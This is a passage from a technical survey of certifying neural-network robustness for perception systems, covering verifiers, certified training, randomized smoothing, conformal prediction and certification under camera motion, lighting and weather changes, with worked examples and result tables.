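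- For convolutional networks, transformers and detectors, α,β-CROWN has the best record and handles the widest range of layers. NeuralSAT needs no tuning for each problem, which may matter to a team without a verification specialist.
- For a small network with few inputs, several tools are strong enough. Three solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, so the licence or ease of installation may decide.
- For a small ReLU network whose failures the team wants to map in full, exact star sets are the natural choice.
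- For a small network that branch and bound cannot settle, mixed-integer programming with tight bounds from α-CROWN is worth trying. α,β-CROWN offers this combination, but it needs a licence for the commercial solver Gurobi.

The word "proved" can mean different things in different tools. SobolBox estimates the output range by sampling and optimisation, and its developer calls its positive answers "high-confidence but unsound". NNV and n2v also offer a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Even a sound method can give a wrong answer because of rounding errors or a bug, so a second verifier that uses a different method is a useful check.

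Reports should list proved, falsified and unsolved images separately, along with the perturbation radius and the time limit. Counting unsolved images as failures gives a lower bound on the proportion of images on which the network is robust, and counting them as robust gives an upper bound.

### Training networks to be provable

A team can also change the network to make proofs easier. In adversarial training, the team searches each ball for an image that the network gets wrong and trains the network on it. This makes counterexamples rarer, but the bounds may remain too loose for a proof.

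Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the worst error in the ball. The bound usually comes from intervals, which are quick enough to compute millions of times. In the small network above, halving the weights into h₁ and h₂ limits both units to values between 0 and 1. Intervals then give y ≥ 0.5, which proves the property without splitting. But h₁ and h₂ also respond half as strongly to their inputs. Training on such bounds can make a network less sensitive to differences that matter for the correct answer, which lowers its accuracy.

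MTL-IBP, the method used for the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, combines the losses from adversarial training and interval bounds. Ladner and colleagues give the following results for its six networks, where certified accuracy is the share of test images with a correct label and a proof:

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy on original images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
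| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Training for a radius of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowers the standard network's accuracy on original CIFAR-10 images by 26 percentage points. The larger radius is only about 3% of the brightness range. The table has no ordinarily trained version of these networks, so it does not show the total accuracy lost by training for robustness. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers often exceed 95% accuracy, but many of them use larger architectures.

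This tradeoff is often bad for a perception component. A classifier that mislabels 43% of unaltered images is unusable, whatever it guarantees for the others. At 2/255, less accuracy is lost, but the proof covers much smaller changes. A team should therefore compare the additional errors on unaltered images with the errors the certificate rules out, for the objects and distances that matter to the safety of the whole system.

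The timeouts also make networks harder to compare. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 percentage points lower than the standard network's. But if both networks were robust on every image that timed out, the standard network would reach 72.6% and the wide one 74.6%. The wide network may be more robust, although α,β-CROWN could not establish that within 1,000 seconds per image.

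## Certifying robustness by random sampling

Randomized smoothing can certify robustness for networks that are too large for any verifier, because it only needs to run the network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. If that class wins clearly enough, a theorem gives a radius within which no change to the image can alter the result. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the version of this theorem in general use, which gives larger radii for the same votes than earlier proofs did.

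### The theorem

Let f be the original network, known as the base classifier. The noise is a separate random number for every colour value, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to assign to a noisy copy of its input. Suppose f assigns class A to noisy copies of an image x with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2. Then g returns A for every image whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

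R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations: 0 for 50%, 1 for 84.1% and 2 for 97.7%. With σ = 0.5 and p = 97.7%, the radius is 1.

The proof is based on the worst base classifier that fits the votes. Shifting the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The base classifier f assigns a share p of the original cloud to class A, but the remaining share could lie anywhere. It reduces class A's share of the shifted cloud most if it lies at the far end of the original cloud in the direction of δ, where the shift increases the probability most. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with A on the near side. The boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x for the near side to contain a share p of the original cloud. Class A keeps its majority until the centre of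 the cloud crosses that boundary.

In the example, the boundary is at distance 1. After a shift of 0.6, the centre is still 0.4 (0.8 standard deviations) short of the boundary, so A receives at least 78.8% of the votes. The votes alone cannot justify a larger radius, because the worst classifier would change its answer just beyond R. The proof makes no assumptions about the network's layers, so it holds for networks of any size or architecture.

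### From votes to a radius

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, insert it into the formula and return the candidate with its radius. Otherwise abstain.

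As with learned contracts, reusing the first samples would tend to overstate the share.

If all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, because a unanimous vote would have a probability below 0.001 for any smaller p. The inverse normal CDF of this bound is 3.81, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.91. Hoeffding's inequality would give a radius of only 1.26. The following table shows the radius for other vote counts, and also the radius spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image.

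| Votes for the candidate | Lower bound on p | Radius | Change per colour value, in grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.993% | 1.91 | 1.25 |
| 99.9% | 99.865% | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 98.90% | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 89.7% | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 59.5% | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The certified radius grows slowly with the number of samples. With a unanimous vote, it is 1.60 for 10,000 noisy copies and 2.17 for a million. The noise has a standard deviation of 127.5 grey levels in every colour value, which is far larger than the changes in the table.

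### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a team that installs the original network has no guarantee for it. To keep the guarantee, the system must also classify noisy copies of every camera frame in operation, though fewer than for certification. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to classify one ImageNet photograph using 100 copies. At 30 frames a second, a car using 100 copies per frame would need 3,000 classifications a second.

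The operational procedure also abstains if the vote is too close. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause abstentions even inside the certified radius by moving the image to a point where two classes almost tie. The rest of the system therefore needs a safe response to abstentions, such as slowing down.

Each certificate covers the inputs near one image and has at most a 0.1% chance of being false. Predictions in operation have a separate error probability. If that is also 0.1%, a system processing 30 frames a second could give, on average, up to 108 answers an hour that differ from the ideal smoothed classifier's. The rate would be that high only if the top two classes were nearly tied in almost every frame, but an attacker would try to create such frames.

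*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that any chance of a false certificate rules smoothing out for security-critical use, and that reducing this chance takes many more samples. However, when the vote is unanimous, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million requires only twice as many samples for the same radius. If the number of samples stays at 100,000, the radius falls from 1.91 to 1.82. *LipNeXt* offers deterministic guarantees for models with billions of parameters by limiting how fast the output can change with the input. This requires a network designed for the purpose, whereas smoothing works with any classifier.

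### Accuracy and running time

The theorem holds for any network, but an ordinary one rarely recognises images with this much noise. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured this at σ = 0.5 in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. For networks not trained on noisy images, smoothing certified the correct class at any radius, however small, for only 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.4% of ImageNet images. Training on noisy images raised these figures to 63.4% and 56.5%.

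More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier reached an ordinary accuracy of 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1. Its certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.

Certified accuracy can be misleading by itself. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is robust at every radius. If 5% of frames show a vehicle within 10 metres, a component that always answers "no vehicle" has a certified accuracy of 95%. A team should therefore report certified accuracy separately for frames with and without a vehicle.

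Certification took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Lin and colleagues reduced a similar time, 123.5 seconds, to 10.8 seconds by replacing most of the sampling with a formula that treats the network as approximately linear around the image. They report 67.0% certified accuracy at radius 0 for an ImageNet network trained without noise, but with a network trained this way, actual sampling found a certifiable majority for the correct class in only 0.4% of images. The formula's bound therefore does not describe how such a network classifies noisy images. The published procedure also subtracts nothing from the bound to account for approximation error, so these results are not reliable certificates for the smoothed classifier.

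Smoothing is also weak against maximum-change perturbations. Covering a change of 8/255 in every value of a 224 by 224 image requires a Euclidean radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying that radius would require noise with σ = 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range. Larger images can tolerate somewhat more noise because neighbouring pixels are similar, but not this much. Other kinds of noise may not solve the problem either. In the title of a 2020 paper cited by Lin and colleagues, Blum and colleagues write that smoothing "might be unable to certify ℓ∞ robustness for high-dimensional images".

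### Removing the noise first

Denoised smoothing recovers much of the lost accuracy. It places a denoiser, a model that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the two models together count as the base classifier. Salman and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 with denoisers trained for the purpose. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model instead, an image generator that learns by removing noise. For each noisy copy, they proceed as follows:

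1. Find the stage of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ.
2. Rescale the noisy image to the form that the model expects at that stage.
3. Run the denoiser once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the result.

A single denoising step gave better accuracy than the usual sequence of many small steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest that repeated steps add new noise and make the denoiser produce false details. Their denoiser uses colour values from −1 to 1, so they halve the radius to state it on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

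Without retraining either model, they certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with 33% for the 2020 method. At radius 3, they certified only 13.1%, while the best earlier method certified 23.4%. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace part of the loss to errors in the denoiser's noise estimate, which distort the image the classifier receives. They search for noise that makes these distortions especially harmful and fine-tune the classifier on the results.

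In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) avoid the separate denoiser by training one network to give clean and noisy versions of the same image similar representations. Their smaller model took 6 seconds to certify an image with 10,000 noisy copies, compared with almost 4 minutes for Carlini and colleagues' method on the same hardware.

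*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each image. This could invalidate the certificate, since a small change to the image might lead to a different σ. The method therefore also uses smoothing to certify the choice of σ, and takes the smaller of the two certified radii. The error probabilities of the two certificates add up, so each is allowed an error probability of α/2. Certification takes about 60% longer than with a fixed σ.

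### The best ImageNet results

The table gives certified accuracy in percent at different Euclidean radii.

| Work | Test images | Noisy copies | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 100,000 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 500 | 100,000 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | – |
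| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 10,000 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | – | 10,000 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures of 2025 and 2026, but tested only 100 images. Their 74% at radius 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 82%, which includes the 2022 result. Their improvement at radius 1.5 is too large to be explained by sampling error. Lin and colleagues' 2026 figures, even taken at face value, are lower, at 58.2% for radius 0.5 and 46.5% for radius 1.0.

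Differences in set-up can matter more than differences between methods. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported 53.0% certified accuracy at radius 1.5 for *DiffSmooth*, but when Lei and colleagues reran the method with 10,000 noisy copies and their own choice of classifier, it reached at most 28.2%.

Each row except the last also combines classifiers with different noise levels and lists the best result at each radius, so no single deployed classifier achieves the whole row. Sun and colleagues' method achieves its whole row, but in their own paper a fixed σ of 0.5 certified more images at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 (64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%). Choosing σ for each image, as their method does, helped only at radius 2, which σ = 0.5 cannot reach with 10,000 copies.

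### Distances, boxes and pixels

A network that estimates a distance has no majority class, so a team can use the median of its noisy estimates instead. By the argument in the proof, if the image moves by r, the new median stays between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) quantiles of the original noisy estimates. For r = σ = 0.5, these are the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. In the braking example, the estimate at a true distance of 23.25 metres must not exceed 30 metres. The team can certify that the median meets this limit for all images within distance 0.5 if at least about 8,530 of 10,000 noisy estimates are 30 metres or less. This is slightly more than 84.1% of the estimates, to allow for sampling error at α = 0.001.

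Object detectors are harder to smooth because the number of boxes varies between noisy copies, so a team has to match the boxes before it can take medians of their coordinates. Alternatively, it can ask a yes-or-no question about the whole output, such as whether any vehicle box reaches into the lane ahead, and take the majority answer across the copies. The certificate then covers that answer but not the exact position of the box.

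For segmentation, each pixel is assigned the class predicted for it most often across the noisy copies. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies this to heat maps of the pixels that influenced a classifier. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so an error probability of 0.1% per pixel would allow about 50 false certificates per image. Dividing the 0.1% among all pixels avoids this and reduces the certified radius only slightly, from 1.91 to 1.79 for a pixel assigned the same class in all of 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5.

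*Beyond Classification* (2025) tests diffusion denoising against several attacks on segmentation, depth estimation and image retrieval. Such results apply only to the attacks tried and do not provide a certified radius.

### Conformal prediction in place of proof

Conformal prediction also relies on sampling, but its guarantee is much weaker. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it is the method behind NNV's probabilistic mode for large networks. The general method, applied to a ball around an image, works as follows:

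1. Choose a probability distribution over the ball, for instance one that makes all its images equally likely.
2. Draw 9,999 images from it and compute the network's margin for each.
3. Record the smallest margin, say 0.2.

If another image is drawn from the distribution chosen in step 1, its margin is below 0.2 with probability at most 1 in 10,000, because each of the 10,000 images is equally likely to have the smallest margin. This probability is over the draw of all 10,000 images, including the new one. For a particular set of 9,999 images, one can say with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.07% of the distribution has a margin below 0.2.

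Neither statement rules out a counterexample. Suppose the margin depends equally on all 150,528 values of an image, and each value may change by up to 1/255. The worst perturbation moves every value by the full 1/255 in the harmful direction. The resulting change in the margin is 672 standard deviations from the average change under uniform sampling, so random sampling would never find this perturbation. A true smoothing certificate, by contrast, holds for every image in the ball.

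The competition report does not specify the distribution for which NNV's guarantee holds. A team has to identify that distribution before quoting a probability from the tool, and should record it with the result.

Conformal prediction can also bound errors on real camera frames. If the 990th smallest of 999 measured distance errors is 1.8 metres, the error on a new frame is at most 1.8 metres with probability at least 99%. This guarantee requires the new frame to come from the same distribution as the calibration frames, so it no longer applies after a change of season or camera. The frames must also be exchangeable. Neighbouring frames from one drive are not, so a team could take one frame from each of 999 drives. Zheng and colleagues suggest including such error bounds, which can vary with the true state, in the contract between perception and the rest of the system.

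### Choosing between a proof and a sampled certificate

If a verifier can settle the property in the available time, a proof is preferable to random sampling. It applies to the original network, has no built-in error probability, and adds no computation when the network is in use. This is worth trying even for large networks if only a few pixels may change.

Randomized smoothing is suitable if the verifier fails, the relevant changes are small in Euclidean distance, and the system can classify many copies of each frame and handle abstentions. A smoothing certificate of any radius is irrelevant if the system can classify each frame only once.

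A team comparing the two methods should convert their guarantees to the same perturbation set. On a 224 by 224 colour image, covering changes of up to 1/255 in every value requires a Euclidean radius of 1.52, so with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, more than 99.9% of the votes must agree. Smoothing cannot certify changes of several grey levels in every value at this resolution, so covering them requires a network trained or designed for deterministic guarantees.

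Conformal prediction suits random disturbances with a known distribution, such as measured sensor noise. It should not be used to support claims about an attacker or the worst image in a set.

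## Certifying changes of viewpoint, lighting and weather

A norm ball lets every pixel change independently by a small amount. In operation, a camera tilt, a change in exposure or a lower sun alters thousands of pixels together, often by a lot. Researchers therefore disagree about how much norm-ball certificates contribute to safety.

### The dispute over norm balls

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend ℓp robustness certificates but first report the main objection, which is that the norm ball models attackers poorly. It understates what real attackers can do, since they need not keep to small pixel changes, and overstates it by assuming that they control every pixel. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) reports another problem, that norm balls around the MNIST training images cover 0% of the test images. The paper instead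 proposes requirements on all images that produce the same pattern of active and inactive units. These requirements cover up to 84% of the test images, but which images they apply to depends on the network under test.

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out that an adversarial example can also receive a certificate, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same. They add that norm balls are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts, and they fear that talk of guarantees will lead users to drop other protections.

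Even a half-pixel camera shift can move an image outside a small norm ball. At a sharp edge between black and white, the shift changes a pixel from 0 to 0.5, so only a maximum-change ball with a radius of at least 0.5 contains the shifted image. Every ball of that size also contains the grey image with every pixel at 0.5. A network can assign only one class to the grey image, so it cannot be robust in such balls around images of two different classes, however fast the verifier is.

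Mangal and colleagues answer that norm-ball robustness is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. A certificate ends the race between attacks and defences within the ball, because it also covers attacks not yet invented. They doubt that a broader notion of similarity can be formally defined. If a second network judged whether two images show the same thing, an attacker could fool both networks at once. They also describe norm balls as building blocks for other requirements, because all rotations up to 10° also form a ball if distance is measured in degrees. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but think users will probably mistake it for a complete one.

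For a perception component, norm balls are relevant if an attacker can alter the digital image between the camera and the network, but they have little to do with a tilted camera or a low sun. The building-block argument is strongest for such physical changes, because the methods for certifying them reuse verifiers that researchers developed for norm balls.

### Describing a change by its parameters

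The alternative is to describe the change by a few physical parameters κ, such as an angle or a brightness, and to prove the property for all their values:

for all κ in B: f(g(x₀, κ)) meets the postcondition

Here g computes how the recorded image x₀ would look after the change, and B is the permitted range. For example, if a workshop can mount a camera to within 2°, B contains the angles from −2° to 2°. For image quality, a team could set B to the range of changes that people tolerate.

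Uniform changes in lighting are the easiest case. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaces each pixel value p with αp + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. Since p is a known number, the new value is linear in α and β, so the change can be added to the network as a first layer with α and β as its only inputs. A few ReLUs can clip the values to the range from 0 to 1. For p = 0.4, a contrast from 0.8 to 1.2 and a brightness from −0.1 to 0.1, the new value lies between 0.22 and 0.58, a change of up to 46 grey levels. The model leaves out shadows because all pixels share the same α and β.

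Rotation is harder because the pixels move. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present Super-DeepG, a faster version of the earlier tool DeepG. It works as follows:

1. For each pixel of the rotated image, apply the inverse rotation to find the matching position in the original image.
2. This position usually falls between pixels, so take a weighted average of the four nearest ones, a method known as bilinear interpolation. The pixel's value is now a function of the angle.
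3. Compute the value at several sample angles. Fit one line below these samples and one above, each with the smallest average gap.
4. Find a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the gap between line and curve can change per degree. Divide the range into N equal pieces, measure the gap in the middle of each, and subtract L times half the width of a piece. If the smallest result is negative, the line may cross the curve by that amount, so shift it accordingly.
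5. Put the lines in front of the network as a new first layer with the angle as its input, and run a standard verifier such as CROWN.

To get tighter lines, a team can divide the range of angles into intervals and repeat steps 3 to 5 for each.

### One pixel under rotation

Suppose a pixel lies 10 pixels to the right of the centre of rotation in an image with horizontal stripes. Its row has brightness 0.2, the next row 0.8 and the one after that 0.4. When the image rotates by θ, the pixel takes its value from a position 10 sin θ rows away in the original. Its value therefore rises from 0.2 at 0° to 0.8 at 5.74°, where that position reaches the bright row, and falls to 0.505 at 10°.

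Samples at 0°, 5° and 10° give 0.2, 0.723 and 0.505. The best lower line is 0.2 + 0.0305θ, with θ in degrees. Several upper lines tie for the smallest average gap, including a flat one at 0.723. The flat line is not a valid upper bound, because it lies below the peak of 0.8, which the samples missed.

The Lipschitz constant corrects the upper line by limiting how fast the pixel's value can change, which is at most 0.105 per degree. With ten pieces of 1°, the highest value in the middle of a piece is 0.775, and the value can rise by at most 0.052 more within half a degree, so a flat line at 0.827 is a safe upper bound. With 100 pieces, the safe bound drops to 0.804. The lower line was already correct, but the same calculation lowers it by 0.003.

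The upper line is still loose, since it allows 0.804 at 0°, where the pixel's value is 0.2. Splitting the range solves this, because between 0° and 1° the curve is almost exactly a straight line from 0.2 to 0.305. Batten and colleagues instead use several lines at once. In this example, the rising line 0.2 + 0.105θ and the falling line 1.2 − 0.069θ follow the peak closely over the whole range.

### Tighter lines or smaller intervals

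Batten and colleagues tested two lines per side on 50 images of handwritten digits, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. They did not split the range, because every interval requires another run of the verifier. For a small convolutional network and rotations up to 10°, they proved 48% of the images robust with two lines per side and 20% with one. For shifts, they proved 32% robust with two lines and none with one.

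Loose bounds can cause false alarms, as a smaller network in the same study illustrates. With single lines as bounds, the verifier reported counterexamples for 74% of images under rotations up to 5° and proved the rest. With two lines, it reported counterexamples for 72%. If both runs used the same 50 images, at least one of the single-line counterexamples was an image that no rotation produces. A team should therefore check a counterexample by rotating the recorded image by the angle it gives and running the network on the result.

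Super-DeepG computes the lines for all pixels in parallel on a graphics processor, so splitting takes little time. The table gives results for 100 test images per data set.

| Images | Rotation | Interval width | Correct without rotation | Proved correct | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 6° | 98% | 86% | 0.13 |
| MNIST | ±30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 1.90 |
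| TinyImageNet | ±5° | 0.02° | – | 18% | 3.73 |

With 6° intervals on MNIST, Batten and colleagues' method verified more images (91%) than Super-DeepG but took 28.3 seconds per image. With 1° intervals, Super-DeepG was faster and more successful. DeepG also reached 98% with 1° intervals but took 211 seconds per image, partly because it ran on an ordinary processor.

Dividing a transformation's range into small intervals cannot fully replace good linear bounds on pixel values. FGV, a tool that gives each pixel only a lowest and highest value, certified 23% of the same CIFAR-10 images even with a million intervals.

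### Moving cameras

A moving camera also changes the perspective, which rotating a flat picture does not reproduce. For flat objects such as traffic signs and runways, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use an exact formula. A homography is a 3 × 3 matrix that relates two views of the same plane:

H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹

K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R and t describe the camera's rotation and movement, and n and d give the plane's direction and distance. Multiplying the pixel position (u, v, 1) by H and dividing the first two numbers of the result by the third gives the pixel's position in the new view.

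Suppose the camera turns sideways by ψ without changing position. A pixel at horizontal distance u from the image centre then takes its value from the horizontal position f tan(ψ + arctan(u/f)), where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 and ψ = 1°, the central pixel takes its value from 17.5 pixels away, and a pixel at u = 400 from 20.4 pixels away. The formula holds for scenes of any shape, because near and far objects do not move relative to each other in the image when a camera only turns.

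Durand and colleagues bounded each pixel's value with two lines above and two below, and tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images per data set. The table shows the percentage of images for which they proved the network robust.

| Camera change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
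| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Durand and colleagues conclude that the networks are highly vulnerable to such movements. The figures don't fully support this conclusion, because the network may fail on an image without a proof only at pixel values that no camera position produces, and 178 of the traffic-sign checks timed out. The distances also depend on an assumed focal length and scene layout, since a handwritten digit has no real position in metres.

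They also tested a classifier, trained without a robustness objective, that decides whether a runway is visible. They certified 16% of test images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1°. An aircraft approaching at 70 m/s covers 10 centimetres in about 1.4 milliseconds, so even a complete set of such proofs would cover very little of a landing.

The MetaRoom benchmark, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, uses a dense three-dimensional point cloud of indoor scenes instead of assuming a flat scene. The point cloud is projected into images for tiny camera movements along one axis or turns about another. The specification gives the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, and the network must keep its label, one of 20, for every combination of values within these ranges. If the projections captured the extremes of every pixel, the 93 proofs by α,β-CROWN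 cover all images from the camera movements, as well as images that no camera position produces. Its six counterexamples may be images of the latter kind. The approach requires a point cloud of the scene, which a car on an unfamiliar road does not have.

### Separate objects and known points

In most scenes, objects move independently. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, give each object its own mask and transformation, then layer the objects over the background. With mask value α, a pixel has the value

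α × object + (1 − α) × background

Suppose an object has brightness 0.9 and the background has brightness 0.2. If a movement raises α, the object's share of a pixel, from 0.3 to 0.6, the pixel's brightness changes from 0.41 to 0.62. In Acrobot, a simulated pair of linked arms, the second arm rotates by its own angle and shifts with the end of the first. Estornell and colleagues compute linear bounds on the colours and masks, combine them into bounds on the image, and pass these through the controller and the dynamics to get a set containing every state the system can reach.

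They demonstrated the method on Acrobot and two other simple simulated tasks. Its bounds cover all images for a range of true states, as conformance to a perception contract requires, whereas the other certificates in this section start from a single photograph. This works only for drawn scenes in which the mask and motion of every object are known exactly.

Other systems locate known points on an object and use them to compute its pose (position and orientation). In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) certify a system that does this for parked aircraft using 23 points. They first work out how far each point may shift before the pose error exceeds its limit. They then treat each pixel as a class, so the requirement that a point stay within its permitted pixels becomes a classification property that standard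 verifiers can handle.

Suppose two wing tips are 30 metres apart, and a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels faces them from 100 metres away. They appear 300 pixels apart in the image. If the distance estimate is wrong by 1 metre, the estimated separation in the image is wrong by about 3 pixels, or 1.5 pixels for each wing tip.

Luo and colleagues define the input set as all blends of the original image with a few altered versions. These blends represent brightness changes exactly, because blending a dark and a bright version gives every level in between, but they fail for movement, because blending two positions of an object gives a double exposure. In the striped image, the pixel ranges only from 0.2 to 0.505 across blends of the 0° and 10° versions, which misses the peak of 0.8. Luo and colleagues also replace the network's softmax operation with average pooling to simplify the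 proof, so a team must check that the result also holds for the original network.

### Smoothing over physical parameters

For networks too large for a verifier, randomized smoothing can sample the parameters of a change instead of adding noise to every pixel. Suppose a system applies random brightness shifts with a standard deviation of 0.1 to copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the network's answers. If the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the radius formula guarantees that the system's answer will stay the same under any further shift up to 0.38, or 97 grey levels. In a 224 by 224 colour image, a shift of that size has a Euclidean norm of 148, compared with the radius of 1.91 for pixel noise with σ = 0.5.

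The calculation requires that shifts add up, so that a shift of 0.1 followed by one of 0.2 equals a shift of 0.3. Researchers call a family of changes resolvable if any two applied in a row equal a single change from the same family. *General Lipschitz* (2023) provides a numerical procedure for certifying resolvable changes and their combinations. Real brightness shifts are resolvable only if no pixel reaches pure black or white, because clipping destroys detail that a later shift cannot restore.

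Rotations are not resolvable in practice either. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, explain that each rotation interpolates and rounds pixel values, so two rotations of 5° give a slightly different image from one rotation of 10°. Depending on how they bound this error, their guarantee is heuristic, holds for a distribution of images, or holds for an individual image. Only the last of these supports a claim about a particular camera frame. *GSmooth* (2022) aims to extend smoothing to more complex changes that are not resolvable.

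All these methods require someone to choose the type of change in advance. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani et al., 2026) derives it from data instead. The method finds the 500 images most similar to a given one and adds noise mainly in the directions in which these images differ. For a classifier that detects smiles, it certified 92% of 100 portraits at a noise setting of 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary pixel noise. The two figures cover different sets of changes because the same setting produces different amounts of noise in the two methods.

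The guarantee also assumes that the noise directions stay fixed at those of the original image. A deployed system would derive them from the altered image, so its answer could differ from the certified one. The same problem arises when σ varies between images.

### Where the formulas run out

Each additional parameter multiplies the number of regions to certify. For MNIST, Super-DeepG used 60 intervals for rotation and 10 × 10 = 100 squares for shifts in two directions. A camera's position and orientation have six parameters, so ten intervals for each would give a million regions. At the speed of the MNIST rotations, about 0.007 seconds per interval, certifying one small image would take almost two hours.

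The recorded image lacks the information needed to reproduce parallax and occlusion. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 10 centimetres sideways, an object 10 metres away shifts by 10 pixels and one 50 metres away by 2. The nearer object uncovers a strip of background that the photograph does not contain. Durand and colleagues exclude such scenes, but new content also appears at the image border when a camera turns. They filled the border with either black or mirrored image content, neither of which a real camera would record. For turns of up to 2.5°, they proved 34% of CIFAR-10 images robust with the black fill and 42% with the mirrored fill.

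Uniform fog has a usable formula if one knows the distance z to each point in the image. A pixel value p becomes

p e^(−kz) + a (1 − e^(−kz))

where k is the density of the fog and a its brightness. Varying k moves every pixel along a known curve, so the steps for rotation apply here too. Rain and glare have no exact formula with a few parameters, because raindrops vary in number, size and position, and glare depends on reflections within the lens. Blending a clear image with a rainy one, as Luo and colleagues' method allows, changes only the strength of one particular pattern of drops. A learned model can stand in for the missing formula, but the proof then covers only the images which that model can produce.

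Even with an exact formula, each certificate starts from one recorded image, so a proof for every rotation of a photograph taken at noon does not cover the same car at dusk. A team can check the formula by photographing a scene at several known camera angles and comparing the measured pixel values with the calculated bounds. Values that fall outside the bounds by more than sensor noise can explain suggest that the formula omits an effect, such as lens distortion or automatic exposure.

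## Testing with generated images

A rule may cover every scene in which a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. Testing it requires many different images that meet this precondition, and recorded data rarely contain enough of them.

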